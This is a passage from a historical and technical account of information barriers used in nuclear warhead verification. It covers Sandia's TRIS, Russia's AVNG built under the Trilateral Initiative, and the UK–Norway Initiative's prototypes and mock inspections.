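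The uncertainties include an allowance for legitimate differences between items. In Seager's 2007 slides, *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)*, the allowance is 1 percent for the group containing the 186 keV uranium peak but 30 percent for the group containing the uranium-232 peak, because the amount of uranium-232 varies. The comparison leaves out two groups, one of them because it contains a peak that varies in plutonium.

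The visitor could make several checks that CIVET did not offer:

- A scanner induced small electric currents in the steel can and recorded the random crystal pattern in its welds. In about ten minutes it could identify the can and find holes that somebody had drilled and filled.
- The inspector typed in a number, and each computer combined it with its software to produce a "hash", a short value that changes if any of the software changes. The inspector compared the result with one from an identical processor whose software they trusted.
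- Host and inspector each supplied a random number when they made a template. From both numbers the red computer generated a secret key, signed the template with it and lost the key when switched off. Afterwards neither party could alter the template without invalidating the signature, and the inspector never had to see its contents.

The hash depends on a fresh number, so a rigged device cannot replay a stored answer. But it could hash a clean copy of the software while running a different version. The steel can makes it difficult to tamper with the device after the first scan, but the scan cannot show what was inside when the host welded the can shut. Inspectors would need to watch the assembly or cut open duplicates.

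Weber, Strother and colleagues, who worked on the next version of TRIS, describe two other gaps in the first one in *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)*. The analyser sat outside the protected can, and one programmable chip held data that the software check did not cover. An altered analyser could have fed a false spectrum to an unaltered processor. Sandia had already planned to move the analyser's function inside the can. Its engineers have kept the division between red and black computers. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)*, by Hamel, Hammon and colleagues (2024), describes a third version.

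### Attribute systems and the 2000 demonstration

Sandia had first used the red and black arrangement in 1999 in the Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS). TRADS tested whether a weapon or component contained more than a set mass of plutonium and whether its ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was consistent with weapons-grade material. The display showed only "yes", "no" or "failure".

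Mitchell and Tolk (2000), in *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System*, explain that TRADS needed only one germanium detector. It estimated mass from peaks in the gamma-ray spectrum and from gamma rays that had lost a little energy on the way out, which indicates how much material they crossed. Plutonium absorbs many of its own gamma rays, so this method gives a minimum mass. Seager notes that the mass threshold might therefore have to be set well below the real mass, which would also make it easier for a host to pass off a smaller amount of plutonium as a full component.

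In August 2000 the United States ran the Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Kouzes and colleagues describe it as showing that an attribute system behind an information barrier could make the measurements needed for non-proliferation without compromising classified information. This stated purpose mainly concerned the host's side of the dilemma, protecting classified information. The Los Alamos papers listed in NTI's *Information Protection & Information Barriers* include the demonstration's functional requirements and a design for its security watchdog. A 1999 paper on the list proposes a system with the same name for a "Mayak/PPIA Demonstration", so the designers probably had the Russian plutonium store at Mayak in mind from the start.

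### The working groups' design rules

Two joint groups from the US Departments of Defense and Energy turned this experience into general requirements. The Information Barrier Working Group set out functional requirements for barriers in 1999, and Seager and colleagues cite it for two basic demands, one corresponding to authentication and the other to certification. The Authentication Task Force began work in September 2000, with separate groups on hardware, software, procedures and policy, and produced the 2001 definitions of authentication and certification.

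Its first rule was simplicity. The inspector has to examine every function in the device and every interaction between them, so an unnecessary feature adds far more to the cost of authentication than to the purchase price. Kouzes and colleagues suggest choosing an older processor if a newer one has many features the measurement doesn't need. They also recommend a minimal operating system or none. CIVET fit this advice better than TRIS, whose software included an operating system.

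The parts also had to be easy to inspect. In *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems* (2001), Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues ask for connections that an inspector can trace by eye, which rules out hand-wired boards. They also ask for complete source code and the compilers that turn it into a working program. Without the source code, the inspector's experts would have to reconstruct it from the finished program, at a huge cost. Kouzes and Fuller wanted inspectors to photograph the circuit boards on site and compare the pictures with a duplicate, because a joint inspection leaves little time for anything else.

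The third rule, that the device should retain nothing sensitive when switched off, mainly serves the host. If the spectrum disappears with the power, nobody can recover it from a stolen or discarded device. The rule also helps the inspector, because a host might hide an altered program in permanent memory. Geelhood and colleagues require designers to identify all such memory and disclose its contents. They also note that recording raw data could help with private authentication, but under this rule none remain after a classified measurement. An inspector who later suspects a result can repeat the measurement but cannot re-examine the first one.

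### Why the host supplies the machine

Seager and colleagues rank protecting classified information above the inspector's confidence, and write that this priority "dictates" that the host provide the equipment. The host's safety and security officers must approve anything that operates beside weapon components, which is easier if their own laboratories built it. Searching a foreign machine is much harder, as the Russian list of disguised memory chips suggests. Inspectors also cannot take a machine home once it has been used, so a state that brought its own would lose it after the first classified measurement.

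These are strong reasons, but they do not quite prove that host supply is necessary. Under START, the host examined the inspector's neutron detectors without building them. The parties could also divide the work, as later experiments did by splitting the supply of hardware and firmware between them. Full host supply was the cautious choice because a single hidden transmitter could reveal a weapon design.

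The inspector could establish only a few things about a host-supplied machine. Testing it with known sources could show that it was badly designed, wrongly assembled or broken. Seals, hashes and photographs could show, within the limits of those checks, that it matched a duplicate the inspector had studied at home. None of this could rule out a hidden switch. Geelhood and colleagues observe that functional testing would expose one only if the host had to supply the trigger.

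### The plan for Mayak

The United States was paying for a store at Mayak in Russia that would hold up to 50 tons of plutonium from dismantled weapons. American inspectors would need evidence that the plutonium came from weapons and stayed in the store. Geelhood and colleagues describe a plan under which Russia would build the monitoring equipment. A Recording Device with a germanium detector would check each arriving canister for plutonium with a weapons-grade isotopic ratio. An Attribute Measurement System would then measure a sample of stored canisters, with a neutron counter added to check the plutonium's mass and confirm that it was not oxide. Both systems would show little more than pass or fail. Cameras, seals and radiation sensors would monitor the store between inspections.

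Sampling works well if the instrument gives correct results. When a fraction f of the canisters is false, the chance that n random picks include at least one of them is about 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If one canister in ten were false, 22 picks would find one about 90 percent of the time. If a hidden switch makes the instrument pass every false canister, measuring more canisters does not help.

Geelhood and colleagues therefore argued that authentication had to shape the design from the beginning. If the United States could not establish that the Russian equipment was credible, they wrote, it would be much cheaper to trust Russia's declaration about the canisters. The same limited budget had to cover designing, building and authenticating the equipment. In October 2001, when Kouzes and Fuller described the project, the two governments were still negotiating how to develop the measurement systems. The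 Trilateral Initiative, a parallel effort with the International Atomic Energy Agency, was developing its own plutonium instrument.

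## The Trilateral Initiative and a jointly designed plutonium instrument (1996–2010)

In 1996 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United States and Russia began the Trilateral Initiative, a study of how IAEA inspectors could confirm that plutonium and uranium from the two countries' weapons programmes never returned to them. The agency's existing agreements with the two states did not suit this purpose, because they let a state withdraw material it had offered for inspection. Mayhew's *Verification Is Possible* describes a model agreement under which the material would stay under monitoring indefinitely, or until its owner had consumed or diluted it so far that it was no longer usable.

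The two states wanted to be able to submit plutonium in forms that were still secret, possibly including whole warhead components. They had their own secrets to protect, and Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to help others acquire nuclear weapons, even indirectly. IAEA inspectors come from many countries, so a measurement that revealed a design feature could have put the host in breach of the treaty.

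### Why ordinary safeguards equipment was unsuitable

The IAEA already owned instruments that could measure plutonium well, and it knew how to authenticate them. But with weapon plutonium, those instruments would have shown the inspector classified figures, as American, Russian and IAEA experts explain in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001).

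Inspectors also normally check their instruments with reference samples they have measured independently. The best samples come from the inventory under inspection, but measuring those would have revealed classified information. The host could offer only unclassified samples, which might be quite unlike the real items, so the experts needed methods that inspectors could calibrate on one kind of plutonium and trust on another.

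The parties agreed on three attributes. The container had to hold plutonium, the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 had to be below 0.1, and the plutonium mass had to exceed a threshold. They left the threshold open at first, expecting to set it separately for each inventory.

The parties also had to decide who would supply the equipment. According to Mayhew, if the IAEA had supplied it, the American or Russian authorities would have examined it by undisclosed methods, and might have rejected it without giving a reason or returning it. If they had accepted it, the agency would have had to establish that nobody had altered it during the examination. The working group decided that all three parties should take part in designing, manufacturing, testing and authenticating the equipment.

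### How the AVNG measured plutonium

The instrument, called the AVNG (Attribute Verification with Neutrons and Gamma rays), measured plutonium inside a sealed AT-400R storage container and was meant for the Russian store at Mayak. A germanium detector recorded the gamma-ray spectrum. Software confirmed the presence of plutonium from its characteristic peaks, then compared the strength of plutonium-240 and plutonium-239 emissions in a narrow band near 640 keV. The container wall blocks about the same fraction of gamma rays of nearly equal energy, so it has little effect on the ratio.

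The mass measurement needed more than the total neutron count that inspectors had used under the INF and START treaties. When a plutonium-240 nucleus splits spontaneously, it often releases two or three neutrons at almost the same instant. Alpha particles striking light elements such as oxygen release neutrons one at a time. A neutron multiplicity counter records how often neutrons arrive singly, in pairs and in threes, and from these three rates software can estimate the amount of plutonium-240. In simplified form, the total plutonium mass is then

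M = m₂₄₀ / f₂₄₀,

where m₂₄₀ is the mass of plutonium-240 and f₂₄₀ is its share of the plutonium, which comes from the gamma-ray measurement. (The full calculation also allows for plutonium-238 and plutonium-242, which split spontaneously too.)

Two of the test sources show why both measurements are necessary. One held about 3.5 kilograms of plutonium with 6.5 percent plutonium-240, or about 227 grams of that isotope. The other held one kilogram with 18 percent, or about 180 grams. With a neutron measurement alone, the two would have looked fairly similar, although the first was well above the 2-kilogram mass threshold and the second well below it.

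The counter had to be efficient because it is hard to detect several neutrons from one event. In *Progress of the AVNG System*, Budnikov, Bulatov and colleagues (2005) describe three rings of helium-3 tubes, 164 in all, set in polyethylene around the container. They calculated that the counter would detect about 30 percent of the neutrons. At that efficiency, it would detect all three neutrons of a given trio less than 3 percent of the time.

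### The barrier

The joint specification followed the American barriers of the 1990s in its main features, including shielding and memory that lost its contents when the power went off. Langner and colleagues also wanted the neutron and gamma-ray measurements to run at the same time, so that the device would hold secret data for less time.

The All-Russian Research Institute of Experimental Physics (VNIIEF), a nuclear weapons laboratory in Sarov, turned the specification into a shielded module measuring 3.7 by 2.55 by 2.2 metres. One compartment held the detectors and the other held the electronics in their own shielded rack. Infrared sensors monitored both compartments, and opening a door during a secret measurement cut the power. American designers had used shielded cabinets instead of a room. Smith and Macarthur (2019), in *AVNG*, write that the Russian system also relied more on software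 to control access to information. The Russian system ran eCos, a small open-source operating system.

In normal use, only the operator's panel was outside the module, to which it was connected by optical fibre. It had three pairs of red and green lamps, one pair for each attribute, and further lamps showing the current step in the procedure. Razinkov, Kondratov and colleagues explain in *The Design and Implementation of the AVNG Measurement System* that the operator could not take a measurement before completing a calibration and a background reading. This mattered to the inspector because a badly calibrated detector could also give a green light.

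In the AVNG's open mode, an external screen showed the spectrum, the neutron results and the calculated values. Reference sources came in AT-400R containers with two grooves cut into the side, and optical sensors had to detect the grooves before the system would enter open mode, so an operator could not display a secret spectrum by pressing the wrong button. Razinkov, Kondratov and colleagues note in *AVNG System Objectives and Concept* (2010) that nobody could mistake the grooves for ordinary wear.

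The designers used two computers to keep the measurement software from detecting the mode. One controlled the sequence and received the signals from the container and door sensors, while the other took the measurements and calculated the results. Information could pass only from the measurement computer to the control computer (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010, *AVNG Authentication Features*), so the measurement computer received no sensor signal showing whether the container held a test source.

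However, the detectors could have supplied the same information. The reference sources were plutonium oxide made from reactor fuel, whereas plutonium in weapons is metal. Oxide gives off many more single neutrons because alpha particles strike its oxygen. The multiplicity analysis has to allow for this difference, so a hidden program could have used it to recognise a test. The one-way link removed the easiest trigger for such a program, but an inspector would still have had to examine the software on the measurement computer.

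Secure mode also made faults hard to find. Two American prototypes, which the laboratories demonstrated in 1999 and 2000, had intermittent problems that appeared only in secure mode, when no diagnostic information was available. Langner and colleagues suggested giving the host private access to error codes to help with repairs. Because this would also give the host information about the machine that the inspector lacked, they proposed a data barrier to show that the host was only reading the codes.

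### Construction and the plutonium standards

The three parties wrote the requirements together, but the United States paid for the AVNG and VNIIEF built it. The contract dates from 30 November 2001. The trilateral work ended in 2002, and two American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, continued with VNIIEF on the instrument. By mid-2005 VNIIEF had made the main units and was waiting for Los Alamos to export the measuring equipment. The analysis software was based on two American programs, one for the gamma-ray spectrum and one for the neutron data. The host therefore assembled an instrument that contained a good deal of the other side's technology.

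VNIIEF also changed the electronics during construction. More than a hundred signal lines ran to the two computers, and circuits that its engineers had assembled from individual components proved unreliable. The engineers switched to ready-made modules that each did one clearly defined job. Thron and colleagues point out that this made it easier to work out what the system was meant to do.

In *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* (2010), Luke, a physicist at Livermore, writes that the main authentication measure was joint measurements of plutonium standards with the AVNG, which the Americans insisted on. He calls this a "first order" solution, not an ideal one.

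The standards took years of work. Livke, Hauck and colleagues, in *Reference Material Manufacture and Certification for the AVNG*, describe how the Mayak plant made three batches of oxide from spent reactor fuel and filled four steel containers. Their certified contents were:

| Plutonium mass | Ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 |
|---|---|
| 0.994 kg | 0.072 |
| 3.477 kg | 0.072 |
| 0.999 kg | 0.254 |
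| 2.006 kg | 0.107 |

Mayak and Russia's Institute of Physics and Power Engineering (IPPE) analysed samples of each batch. IPPE then tested the filled containers, using four different neutron counters because the containers were large and impurities added stray neutrons. One batch contained 0.127 percent fluorine, an especially strong source of single neutrons, although the specification limit was 0.005 percent. American experts received the acceptance data and confirmed that the data matched the certificates. The containers then travelled to Sarov under seal.

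The Americans thus took the standards partly on trust. Russian institutes made, sampled and measured them, and the Americans checked the analysis of the Russian data. That was reasonable for a prototype, and a falsified standard would probably have produced inconsistencies among the methods. In a real inspection, the inspector would want to measure the standards with their own equipment, which was possible because the material was unclassified.

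### Three days at Sarov

VNIIEF demonstrated the AVNG to American and Russian observers in June 2009. Kondratov, Livke and colleagues (2010) report in *AVNG System Demonstration* that the Americans sat in a conference room in an open part of the site, while the instrument and the plutonium were in a secure area. The operators made measurements in the mornings and filmed them without a break, and in the afternoons the observers watched the video with Russian experts who could answer questions.

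The observers needed evidence that the film was genuine. Each morning they handed over an unpredictable object, such as an airline baggage tag, that had to appear in that day's recording. They telephoned the secure area and asked the operators to smile and wave at the camera. They also chose which plutonium source came next, and asked the operators to attempt a calibration with the empty container, which failed, as it should have.

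The operators made seven measurements of test sources. The last column gives the lights a correct instrument would show, in this order: plutonium present, ratio below 0.1, and mass above 2 kilograms.

| Day | Source | Mode | Correct lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 kg, ratio 0.07 | open | green, green, red |
| 1 | 3.5 kg, ratio 0.07 | open | green, green, green |
| 2 | 1 kg, ratio 0.25 | open | green, red, red |
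| 2 | Imitator without plutonium | open | red, red, red |
| 2 | 1 kg, ratio 0.07 | open | green, green, red |
| 3 | 1 kg, ratio 0.25 | open | green, red, red |
| 3 | The same source with its groove filled in | secure | green, red, red |

Kondratov and colleagues report that the correct pattern appeared every time. The imitator combined a neutron source with europium, which emits gamma rays over a wide range of energies, and would probably have passed a simple neutron count. The operators also opened doors during measurements, pressed the emergency stop and switched off the mains supply. In these tests the computers carried out a controlled shutdown and then cut the power.

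The demonstration gave good evidence that the design could measure the three attributes and that its safety interlocks worked. It was a weaker test of the thresholds, because none of the seven measurements used the 2-kilogram source, which lay close to both. *Testing the AVNG* (2010) does describe earlier tests of the thresholds with the reference sources. The one secure measurement used a source that should fail two attributes, and the programme included no classified item.

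The evidence that the machine had not been rigged was weaker. The baggage tag and the telephone calls made it hard to substitute an old film, but a live film of a rigged machine would have passed the same checks. Thron and colleagues say that authenticating such a system generally involves many layers of measures and does not produce absolute confidence. White's *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems* (2012) records that the AVNG was certified for use at the Russian facility, but on authentication it mentions only features and procedures "to aid" the process. *Third Generation Attribute Measuring System*, which describes a later American project, says of the field as a whole that authentication "has not been truly exercised in the past".

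### What the joint design achieved

Luke's first lesson is to keep the problem narrow. The parties had fixed the three attributes and assumed from the start that all of them needed a barrier, so Russia did not have to analyse what each measurement might reveal, a discussion that would have excluded the Americans. His second lesson is to keep technical experts in constant contact. In the early years they met twice a year, and they also held monthly conference calls and exchanged e-mail freely. Luke still thought they should have communicated more.

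He also thought the project took much too long. Many people left over the years, which caused further delays, though he attributed part of the delay to budgets and policy makers. A treaty partner could hardly wait eight years for its first instrument, but an agreement similar to the one the AVNG was built for could start from the existing design and specifications.

MacArthur (2011), in *Joint Development*, separates two questions an inspector asks about a device, "Could it work?" and "Is it working?" Joint design is a good way to answer the first, because the inspector's experts know every part and why it is there. The American observers recognised all the components of the AVNG. Joint design does not directly answer the second question, and MacArthur warns that it may create a false sense of security.

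The AVNG also fell short of full joint development, which would have left each side with its own copy. The published accounts describe a single instrument, which VNIIEF built and kept at Sarov, so the Americans had no identical unit to take apart at home or compare with the Russian one. MacArthur doubts that a second unit would be enough to authenticate the first, and asks whether showing that the host's and inspector's systems remain equal is equivalent to authenticating the host's. It would be if the comparison covered every part that could hide a change, which is difficult to arrange near secret material. Smith and Macarthur call the AVNG jointly developed, and value it partly because it let the United States explore the advantages and disadvantages of joint design and development.

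### Why the Initiative ended

In September 2002 the American and Russian leaders declared that the Initiative had fulfilled its mandate as a feasibility study. They promised further talks among the three parties, but according to Mayhew these never took place. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014) summarises a Vienna seminar where Thomas Shea, who had headed the IAEA's office for the Initiative, and Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, said that new administrations in both countries had decided to end the work. Both speakers regretted the decision as a lost opportunity.

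Mayhew regards the loss of political will as the main cause, but he also lists three issues that the parties had not settled: how to authenticate the equipment, who would pay, and when material was so far beyond military use that monitoring could stop. One unofficial estimate of the cost was $10 million a year. That is small compared with the cost of disposing of the plutonium, so money alone is unlikely to have been decisive.

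The timing supports the political explanation. In September 2001 the principals had reaffirmed the plan to build an instrument, and the two governments kept the AVNG project going after they closed the Initiative. If they had lost faith in the technology, they would more likely have stopped the instrument, but they ended the part that would have committed them to international inspection. This was easy because the Initiative was a feasibility study, which they could call a success without submitting any plutonium.

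Technical problems still mattered, because in 2002 the IAEA had no working instrument for classified plutonium in Russia and would not have had one for years. Mayhew thinks the parties could probably have resolved the open issues with more time. That is plausible for cost but much less certain for authentication, because seven more years of work produced a machine that the IAEA would still have had to authenticate for itself. If the governments had wanted to continue, the agency would have had to choose between accepting limited confidence in a Russian-built device and delaying inspections.

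Mayhew concludes that laboratories should keep working together whatever the political climate, so that a method is ready when governments want one. Luke, however, considers research on "advanced" information barriers a waste of resources when no agreement defines what they must protect, and recommends that each country do more work on its own before the next joint design. The AVNG gives some support to both views. Its engineers finished it without an agreement in force, but they could do so because the Initiative had already specified exactly what to measure.

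## The UK–Norway Initiative (2007–2015)

The American and Russian experts who designed the AVNG already knew what a detector would register from a warhead. In 2007 the United Kingdom began designing a similar instrument with Norway, which has no nuclear weapons and is not allowed to learn how to make them. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), the two governments' working paper for that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), describes this as the first time a nuclear-weapon state and a non-nuclear-weapon state had tried to collaborate in the field. The closest precedent was the IAEA's part in the Trilateral Initiative.

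Article II of the NPT forbids Norway to seek or receive help in making nuclear weapons, so an information barrier that leaked warhead data could put Norway, the inspector, in breach of the treaty as well as the UK, the host. Norway therefore has its own reason to want certification to succeed, which a rival weapons state would not have. But authentication is harder for Norway, because its experts have no warhead data with which to judge whether an instrument's results are plausible, and the British are not allowed to supply any.

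### British studies and a Norwegian review

Britain had worked on the subject since 1998, when a defence review promised to develop ways of verifying reductions in nuclear weapons. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo) describes how scientists at the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes the country's warheads, measured radiation from three British types, the WE177 bomb, Chevaline and Trident. Simple instruments could detect the fissile material, though often only from within a few metres. The scientists also concluded that the raw readings might reveal design details. *The Disarmament Laboratory* (Plant, 2019) adds that American experts cooperated in this work from 2000, though the governments did not acknowledge this for more than a decade. In 2005 Britain presented its results to the NPT conference and invited other states to join in.

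Norway responded with a critical review of the British studies. Its experts noted that governments had published little about information barriers and that the discussion was mostly among scientists in nuclear-weapon states. Other countries might therefore distrust a barrier even if it worked. The reviewers wanted non-nuclear states to take part from early on, preferred simple and familiar technology, and thought inspectors should be free to reverse-engineer the equipment completely. They also asked how much of the manufacturing a non-nuclear state could do, since nuclear-weapon states tended to insist on making such equipment themselves.

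Early in 2007, four Norwegian research institutes met the British Ministry of Defence and the Atomic Weapons Establishment to plan the initiative. VERTIC, the London verification NGO that employed Cliff and his colleagues, became the independent observer. The partners chose two projects, an information barrier and a study of how to admit foreign inspectors to secret facilities.

### The shared design

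The Atomic Weapons Establishment built one prototype in Britain. Two Norwegian laboratories, the Institute for Energy Technology and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, built another from the same joint design. Each prototype had a germanium detector and a battery-powered electronic unit. The unit recorded the gamma-ray energies, and its software checked whether they matched the declared material. The unit then lit a green or red lamp and immediately deleted the data.

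To let both sides search the unit for changes, the designers used standard commercial components, avoided complicated calculations and divided the electronics into modules. Before a measurement, the inspector could ask the host to replace any module, and could then thoroughly check the one removed. After a measurement, the host could still release every module except the one that had processed the data, which is also the most likely place for a hidden program.

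*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and United Kingdom, 2015) reports that the designers wrote the software twice, using the same mathematics, to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. One version was in Ada, a high-level programming language that is fairly easy to read. However, a compiler must translate Ada into the binary code the instrument runs, and the inspector must examine or trust that compiler, which is itself a large program. The other version was in assembly code, which is harder to read but corresponds closely to the processor's own instructions, so it needs only a simple program to translate it. Having both versions also helps catch programming mistakes, since they should give the same result for the same spectrum.

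### From cobalt to plutonium

The first prototypes could recognise only cobalt-60, a radioactive metal that stood in for plutonium. Cobalt-60 emits two strong gamma rays at well-separated energies, so it tested the electronics well but made the analysis easy. According to the UK-Norway Initiative's conference slides, *The United Kingdom* (2012), the partners completed a second jointly agreed system in 2010 and then extended the analysis to plutonium.

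To keep the exact isotopic composition hidden, the software tests only whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold T:

R = m₂₃₉ / m₂₄₀ > T.

This test uses the inverse of the AVNG's isotope ratio, so the AVNG's limit of 0.1 for plutonium-240 relative to plutonium-239 would correspond to a T of 10.

In autumn 2012 the partners tested the barrier at Dounreay, a licensed nuclear site in Scotland, in the presence of inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear safeguards authority. The plutonium samples had a range of isotopic ratios and weighed hundreds of grams each. The partners then changed the analysis to make it more accurate, and in 2014 they tested the new version on internationally recognised standard samples. This avoided a problem with the AVNG tests, in which the host's own institutes had made and certified the test material.

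The partners used the results to estimate how often the barrier would give a false green or a false red in a laboratory. If the errors in the measured ratio are random and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the chance of a green light is

P(green) = Φ((R − T) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and R is the true ratio. An item whose ratio lies two standard deviations above the threshold passes about 98 percent of the time, and an item exactly at the threshold passes half the time. In a laboratory the experimenters know R. In an inspection they do not, and Norway and the United Kingdom called interpreting the light in that situation "the challenge now".

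The treaty would need a rule on repeat measurements. If the barrier wrongly rejected 5 percent of genuine items, an inspector measuring ten of them would have a 40 percent chance of seeing at least one red light, and the host would naturally ask for another measurement. But if a false item had a 5 percent chance of passing each measurement, allowing up to three attempts would raise that chance to 14 percent.

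The isotope ratio also does not measure the amount of plutonium. In 2010 the partners planned to add a mass threshold, although they noted that this would require the host to declare something about the mass. In 2015 they reported only the isotope test. Since the barrier could measure samples of a few hundred grams, a host could presumably get a green light with much less plutonium than a warhead component contains.

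### Torland and Luvania

The partners tried out the first prototypes in a mock inspection. In the scenario, the "Kingdom of Torland", played by Norway, had invited the "Republic of Luvania", a state without nuclear weapons played by Britain, to watch it dismantle one of its last ten Odin gravity bombs. Swapping their real roles let each side experience the other's problems. It also reduced the risk of spreading weapon knowledge, since the Norwegian hosts had only invented secrets to protect. The exercises took place at a Norwegian nuclear site fitted out as a weapons laboratory, and the mock bomb contained a cobalt-60 source.

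During the familiarisation visit in December 2008, the British inspectors toured the site and negotiated the checks they would make. They wanted two lines of defence at every stage in case one failed. They also asked to use the information barrier on the bomb outside its container, arguing that this would show the reading came from the bomb and not from something else in the container. The Norwegians suspected a ploy and refused. Cliff and colleagues report that the inspectors admitted they had partly wanted a longer look at the bomb's shape.

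During the June 2009 monitoring visit, the host dismantled the bomb over several days and presented the nuclear component, or "pit", in a different sealed container at each agreed point. The host supplied all the equipment used in the high-security area, and inspectors could use their own only in an office outside it. They handed over phones and watches, notionally changed into clothes provided by the host, and wrote on numbered notepads, which the host checked before releasing them.

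Before dismantlement began, inspectors swept the rooms with gamma and neutron monitors to make sure no radioactive material was already there. They then sealed possible exits and checked the people, equipment and containers that passed in or out, except for the sealed containers declared to hold the bomb or its parts. They used the information barrier on those containers four times, and it showed green each time. They checked the remaining containers with ordinary detectors, because measuring a container that should be empty would not reveal sensitive information.

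The seals were a good example of equipment that both parties could accept. The host supplied commercial seals, and the inspectors added glitter in an adhesive, which set in a random pattern that nobody could easily reproduce. The inspectors photographed the pattern and took the pictures to their office, where they used their own software on a computer they trusted to flick between old and new images, so that any difference stood out. The host could see that the glitter could not store or transmit secrets. The camera was harder to trust. If the host supplied it, as it supplied everything else in the secure area, a rigged camera could have returned an old picture of an intact seal.

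Nobody checked the information barrier this way during the exercise. The players assumed that both sides had already authenticated and certified all the equipment, and Norway and the United Kingdom wrote in their 2010 paper that these steps "were only played notionally". The planners had not included any cheating either. The four green lights therefore showed that the barrier worked in the field, but not that the inspectors could have noticed a rigged one.

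Several other things went wrong:

- Under the agreed plan, host staff were to take all measurements while inspectors watched. Because of misunderstandings, the inspectors took the measurements themselves. At times they outnumbered the host's staff and worked unsupervised.
- Some seals peeled off painted walls, and the inspectors found it almost impossible to seal vehicles to their satisfaction. Applying and checking the seals also took a great deal of time.
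- An employee who had not heard about the exercise pulled on a door and disturbed the seals. The players used imaginary camera footage to establish what had happened.
- The host covered some of its tools with shrouds. Inspectors could not seal these tools, because the host needed them for the dismantlement, and a shroud could have hidden a radioactive source or a shielded container.

The unsupervised measurements were the most serious failure for the host. An inspector alone with a secret item and a detector of their choosing does not need to defeat an information barrier, so certifying the device does little to protect the host's secrets if the procedures around it break down.

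Both teams nevertheless finished with high confidence that they had met their obligations. The inspectors reported an unbroken chain of custody, four positive readings and "exemplary" cooperation, but accepted that nothing had proved that the object was an Odin bomb in the first place. Specialists call this the initialisation problem. A chain of custody cannot solve it because it only tracks an object from the point where the inspector first sees it.

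### A less cooperative host

In December 2010 the partners held a shorter exercise at the Atomic Weapons Establishment, this time with Britain as the host and Norway as the inspector. The planners told the host to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering help. The Norwegian team had a day of negotiations and a day on site.

The hosts agreed to let inspectors use an information barrier in future inspections, but insisted on supplying and operating it. In return they accepted random selection of the equipment and an inspection to confirm its condition. The two sides tried random selection with the seals. The inspectors chose which ones to use, the hosts attached them and the inspectors checked that they were secure. The UK-Norway Initiative slides describe this process as "awkward", but say random selection partly made up for the hosts' control of the equipment.

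The hosts would not explain how the container was built or provide plans of the building. The Norwegians therefore could not judge whether a seal would hold or whether the hosts could falsify the radiation measurement. The Norwegians completed their tasks but had little confidence in the results. Norwegian participants told Plant that the exercise convinced them that the security restrictions their British colleagues had described were real.

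The contrast with 2009 suggests that much of the inspectors' earlier confidence came from the host's friendliness, though the comparison is rough because the teams, site and task also changed. But a cheating host can easily act cooperative, so inspectors should give a cooperative manner little weight. Later student exercises with King's College London examined this problem, and the researchers distinguished confidence, a judgement based on evidence, from trust, a positive expectation about the other side's motives.

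### What the partners concluded in 2015

In their 2015 working paper, the partners concluded that joint design can help both parties gain confidence in a device. They recommended that the parties agree at the outset on what data to collect, how to analyze it, and every aspect of the hardware and software. The specification should cover the device's whole life, including the limits that the host's safety and security rules will place on its use.

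The partners also found that neither party can plan authentication separately from the inspection procedure, because the procedure determines which threats matter. For example, an inspector needs a stronger way to detect overnight changes to a device if it is kept in the host's store than if it is kept in a sealed room under joint guard. The partners described authenticating equipment to both parties' satisfaction and keeping it under a chain of custody as "elaborate and time-consuming". The 2010 exercise had shown that a host must plan the movement of equipment through its site as carefully as the movement of people.

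Their most useful suggestion for other countries was that methods of authenticating hardware and software involve no weapon secrets. A non-nuclear state can therefore work on authentication, the inspector's half of the dilemma, without approaching the limits of the NPT. Norway could search a circuit board as freely as any weapons laboratory, although it could not have studied a real warhead.

The partners called the barrier a research tool that would be difficult to use in real inspections for several reasons. They had not settled how to interpret a result for an unknown item or solved the initialisation problem. They also warned that a device designed without a particular treaty in mind may be unusable. Luke had drawn a similar lesson from the AVNG.

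### Criticism and replies

One objection is that Britain and Norway, as allies, made the dilemma too easy. Britain put no warhead secret at risk, and Norway had little reason to suspect Britain of cheating. At a London workshop in December 2011, delegates from 12 non-nuclear states found the exercises realistic but noted that real inspections might be more hostile, according to *The UK*, the UK-Norway Initiative's workshop report.

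The objection applies most strongly to claims about certification. The partners reported tests with cobalt and plutonium samples but none with a warhead component, so no British security officer had to decide whether the barrier could safely operate beside one. The Norwegian hosts declared in 2009 that their national security was intact, but the secrets they were protecting were fictional. The objection does not weaken the plutonium results, because a detector measures isotopes equally well whether the partners are allies or adversaries.

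The partners could reply that they had real legal obligations, and that both countries faced scrutiny over whether they might breach the NPT. They had also deliberately made the 2010 exercise more confrontational. Working without secrets also let them publish the complete design, the software, the test data and their studies of software authentication after they finished the project in 2016, as Plant reports. Other researchers can now look for flaws in the barrier, which they could hardly do with an instrument certified for classified use.

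Plant, by contrast, thinks the early technical results "do rather pale" beside what Britain was doing with the United States at the same time. In 2011, for example, the two countries practised monitoring a dismantlement at a working British weapons plant, using a realistic mock-up that contained fissile material. Plant estimates that Britain spent £2–3 million a year on all its verification research, compared with more than £40 billion over a decade on nuclear weapons, and argues that the research served diplomacy more than technical progress. But he credits the Initiative with making such cooperation seem normal. Its work continued in the Quad partnership, which added Sweden and the United States.

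In 2010, Cliff and colleagues considered the concept of an information barrier proven, but pointed out that the detector's signal is unfiltered until it reaches the barrier. Somebody could copy or alter it on the way. Inspecting the electronic unit would not reveal this, however simple its modules were, so the parties also have to authenticate and certify the detector and its cable.

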